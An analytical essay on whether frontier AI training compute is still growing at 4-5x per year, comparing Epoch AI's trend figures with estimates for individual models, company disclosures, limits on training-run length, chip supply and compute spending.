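The compute used in the largest known training runs kept growing by about 4x per year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, until July 2025. Since then, few developers have disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate a leading model's compute, and the few figures that exist point to slower growth. Epoch's published growth rates have barely changed, but they mostly describe earlier years, when more data was available.

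### Epoch's later growth rates

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, gives a headline growth rate of 4.4x per year since 2010 for the training compute of notable models. Its detailed results give 4.7x per year (90% CI 4.3x to 5.2x), based on a line fitted to 428 models. Both rates are slightly above the 4.1x of May 2024, but only 16 months of the 15-year period are new, so a recent slowdown would barely affect either rate.

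The other updated trend, on Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026, is that training compute for the five largest language models has grown 5x per year since 2020. An undated Epoch AI summary of findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for this rate.

The dashboard is dated November 2026, but its trend seems to effectively end with the models of 2025. Epoch AI gives a round figure of about 10,000-fold for total growth since 2020. At 5x per year, that would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to about September 2025. Growth at 5x until November 2026 would have been about 60,000-fold. The undated summary, which links to polling data from July 2026, also still lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

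### The largest models against the trend

Individual models give a more direct test. Starting from GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP in March 2023, growth of 4x and 5x per year predicts the following for the largest models since:

| Model | Release | 4x per year | 5x per year | Estimate | Implied growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 2.9e26 | 4.5e26 | 3.5e26 | 4.4x |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.0e26 | 4.7e26 | 2.1e26 | 3.3x |
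| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 8.4e26 | 5.0e26 | 4.0x |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 2.6e27 | 5.6e27 | nearly 1e27 | about 3x |

The estimates for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. Grok 4's training compute almost exactly matches the 4x-per-year prediction. If the starting point is instead Gemini Ultra, the largest model known in May 2024, training compute grew tenfold in the 19 months to Grok 4, or 4.2x per year.

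This result depends heavily on xAI, which trained two of the only three models in Epoch's table that exceed 1e26 FLOP. Without those two, GPT-4.5 would have held the record in July 2025, and growth since GPT-4 would have been only 2.8x per year. The next largest models are Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2e25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra, at 5.0e25, each with about a tenth of Grok 4's training compute.

The training compute figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, reports that the New York Times put it at nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations. Parekh also describes this as fifty million times the 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1, which works out to about 9e26. According to Parekh, the Times's numbers are based on Epoch's estimates, and the GPT-1 figure matches the one in Epoch's table. The GPT-6 Astra figure is therefore an uncertain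 outside estimate, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

If the estimate is right, Astra used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4 had 14 months earlier, and three to six times less than the 4-5x trend predicts. A shortfall at one date is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the record moves in jumps. Gemini Ultra also held the record for 14 months, and by the end of that time the record was six to nine times below the trend extended from GPT-4. Grok 3 alone then closed the gap. Another developer may also have trained a model larger than Astra without outsiders being able to estimate its size.

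### The largest models and the best ones

The training compute trend among the largest models has become a poor guide to the compute used for the models people consider best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its compute. A threefold rise over that period is 1.6x per year, whereas growth of 4-5x per year would have multiplied compute by 32 to 56. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but it did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

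GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest departure from the trend. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, but Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

The explanation lies in how developers split compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimated that these techniques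 could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten.

As an illustration, Epoch supposed that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform as well. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

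OpenAI could have used these techniques without cutting compute, by applying them to GPT-4.5 or by post-training a smaller model for much longer. Epoch AI argued that it had too little time for either. Post-training at a larger scale needs many experiments and carefully made data, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to run, although Epoch was unsure how much that mattered.

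In the same analysis, Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not remain a low-compute substitute for long. By one estimate, developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training takes nearly as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. It also named possible obstacles, such as shortages of reinforcement learning environments and good pre-training data.

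The specific forecast about GPT-6 seems to have been correct. Going by the figure Parekh reports, Astra used more than four times as much compute as GPT-4.5. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits a return to larger runs but doesn't indicate their size. The broader forecast of a return to trend has less support, because OpenAI's largest known run grew by only about 2.6x per year from GPT-4.5 to Astra. Growth from GPT-5 to Astra must have been faster, since GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

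### Anthropic's 1e26 figure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives rare first-hand data on Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. It has fallen steadily at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But outsiders can't convert a loss curve into FLOP, because both better algorithms and more compute lower the loss.

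A figure for compute came out at the same time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. A follow-up on Twitter clarified that the figure includes post-training.

Anthropic's statement doesn't put an upper limit on the compute used in its largest training run. The wording, which Vladimir Nesov quotes in a reply to backslashN, covers "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some frontier-advancing models, but doesn't name them. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below 1e26 FLOP. Mythos and Fable could be above it, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too.

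The Claude models released in 2026 confirm that the best models are not always the largest. Growth of 4x per year from GPT-4 predicts that the largest model would already use about 1e27 FLOP by January 2026. Most of those Claude models used 1e26 FLOP or less, and Anthropic says some of these advanced the frontier. 1e26 FLOP is five times the compute used for GPT-4 and a fifth of that used for Grok 4.

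The disclosure also let outsiders check their guesses. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with 3e26 FLOP, which is at least three times too high if those models are under the limit. Part of the error may come from assuming that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic, which lets the same hardware complete more operations in the same time than 16-bit arithmetic does. One wrong guess doesn't prove a general bias, but outsiders' guesses about recent models may be too high as well as too low.

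### A trend with missing models

Disclosures like Anthropic's matter because there is so little other information. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for the statistics website Our World in Data, Bachler and two colleagues (2026) note that most of the compute figures on its chart of notable models are Epoch's indirect estimates. Ritchie, one of the co-authors, adds in a summary, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), that half of the models have no estimate at all. In Ritchie's timeline of leading models, no figure comes from a developer, and almost no model from the past year has even a rough estimate. Ritchie points out that the companies know the numbers because regulators require them.

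These gaps affect a top-five trend more than most because the fit uses only the few largest models of each period. In Epoch's table, just four models from 2025 were among the five largest at release: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4. If no estimates arrive for 2026, the fitted line will get no new points, and the dashboard will still show growth of 5x per year even if the actual rate has changed.

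The direction of the error depends on which models are missing. Leaving out very large ones makes growth look too slow, because their points are absent and smaller models take their places in the top five. But the missing models could also be modest in size, and omitting those could make growth look too fast. The fifth-largest model in Epoch AI's table is Gemini Ultra, at 5.0e25 FLOP, so a Claude model from 2026 that used 1e26 FLOP would rank fourth. Adding several such models would lower the recent end of the line, unless enough larger ones were also added to push them out of the top five.

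### More chips, longer runs and better chips

With so few recent estimates, the inputs to training offer another way to judge whether growth can continue. Epoch AI split the growth of frontier models since 2018 into three parts:

| Input | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

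Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6x per year, below the 4.17x that Epoch measured directly. The figures differ because different models are missing different data. Better utilisation may have added about 1.1x per year, but Epoch left it out because it had utilisation data for only 22 models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third.

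Longer training runs are the source of compute growth most likely to stop contributing. Epoch AI found that training time for the five largest language models at each date has grown by 1.4x per year since 2020 (90% CI 1.3x to 1.5x). But beyond a certain length, a developer does better by starting later, because a later run can use better algorithms and chips and may overtake one that started earlier.

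A simple formula shows where the limit falls. Suppose that a developer must finish by a fixed date and trains for T years before it. A longer run gives more training time, but it has to start with older technology. The useful result is proportional to:

T × e^(−rT)

Here r is the rate at which technology improves. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by 3x per year and chip performance per dollar by 1.35x, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The expression is largest when T = 1/r, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this length in May 2027, although the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

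Once training runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only as fast as the computing power used for each run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that this power grows by about 2.4x per year. Dividing the dashboard's 5x by the 1.4x yearly growth from longer runs gives 3.6x. Either rate would put growth below the 4-5x range, unless developers made up the difference by adding chips faster or spreading a run across several clusters.

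### Why capacity and spending are not training compute

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the 4-5x trend. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. If the largest run's computing power grew by 3.6x per year, its share of new chips would have to rise by about 1.4x every year. That share can rise for a while, but not forever. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20-30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

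Capacity sets an upper limit on training compute, but actual runs can be far below it. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has an estimated capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform about 4.7e27 FLOP in three months, which is within the range that the 4-5x trend predicts for September 2026. A run of that size was therefore probably possible in late 2026 for a developer willing to dedicate such a large site to it for three months, although developers also need their chips for experiments and for serving users.

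Company spending has grown faster than chip supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending has grown 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip performance per dollar has also risen by 49% per year since 2023. If the companies' own costs fell at the same pace, spending growth of 3-4x would buy about 4.5-6x more computing power each year.

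These rates measure something different from the 4-5x figure, though the numbers are close. Epoch AI's analysis of company budgets separates compute for research and development from other uses, such as serving customers. The research portion includes experiments as well as final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5, released in 2025, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5.

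The final training run may account for a tiny part of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP and cost around $500 million. At the same price per operation, a 1e26 FLOP Anthropic model would cost about $100 million, or roughly 1% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.
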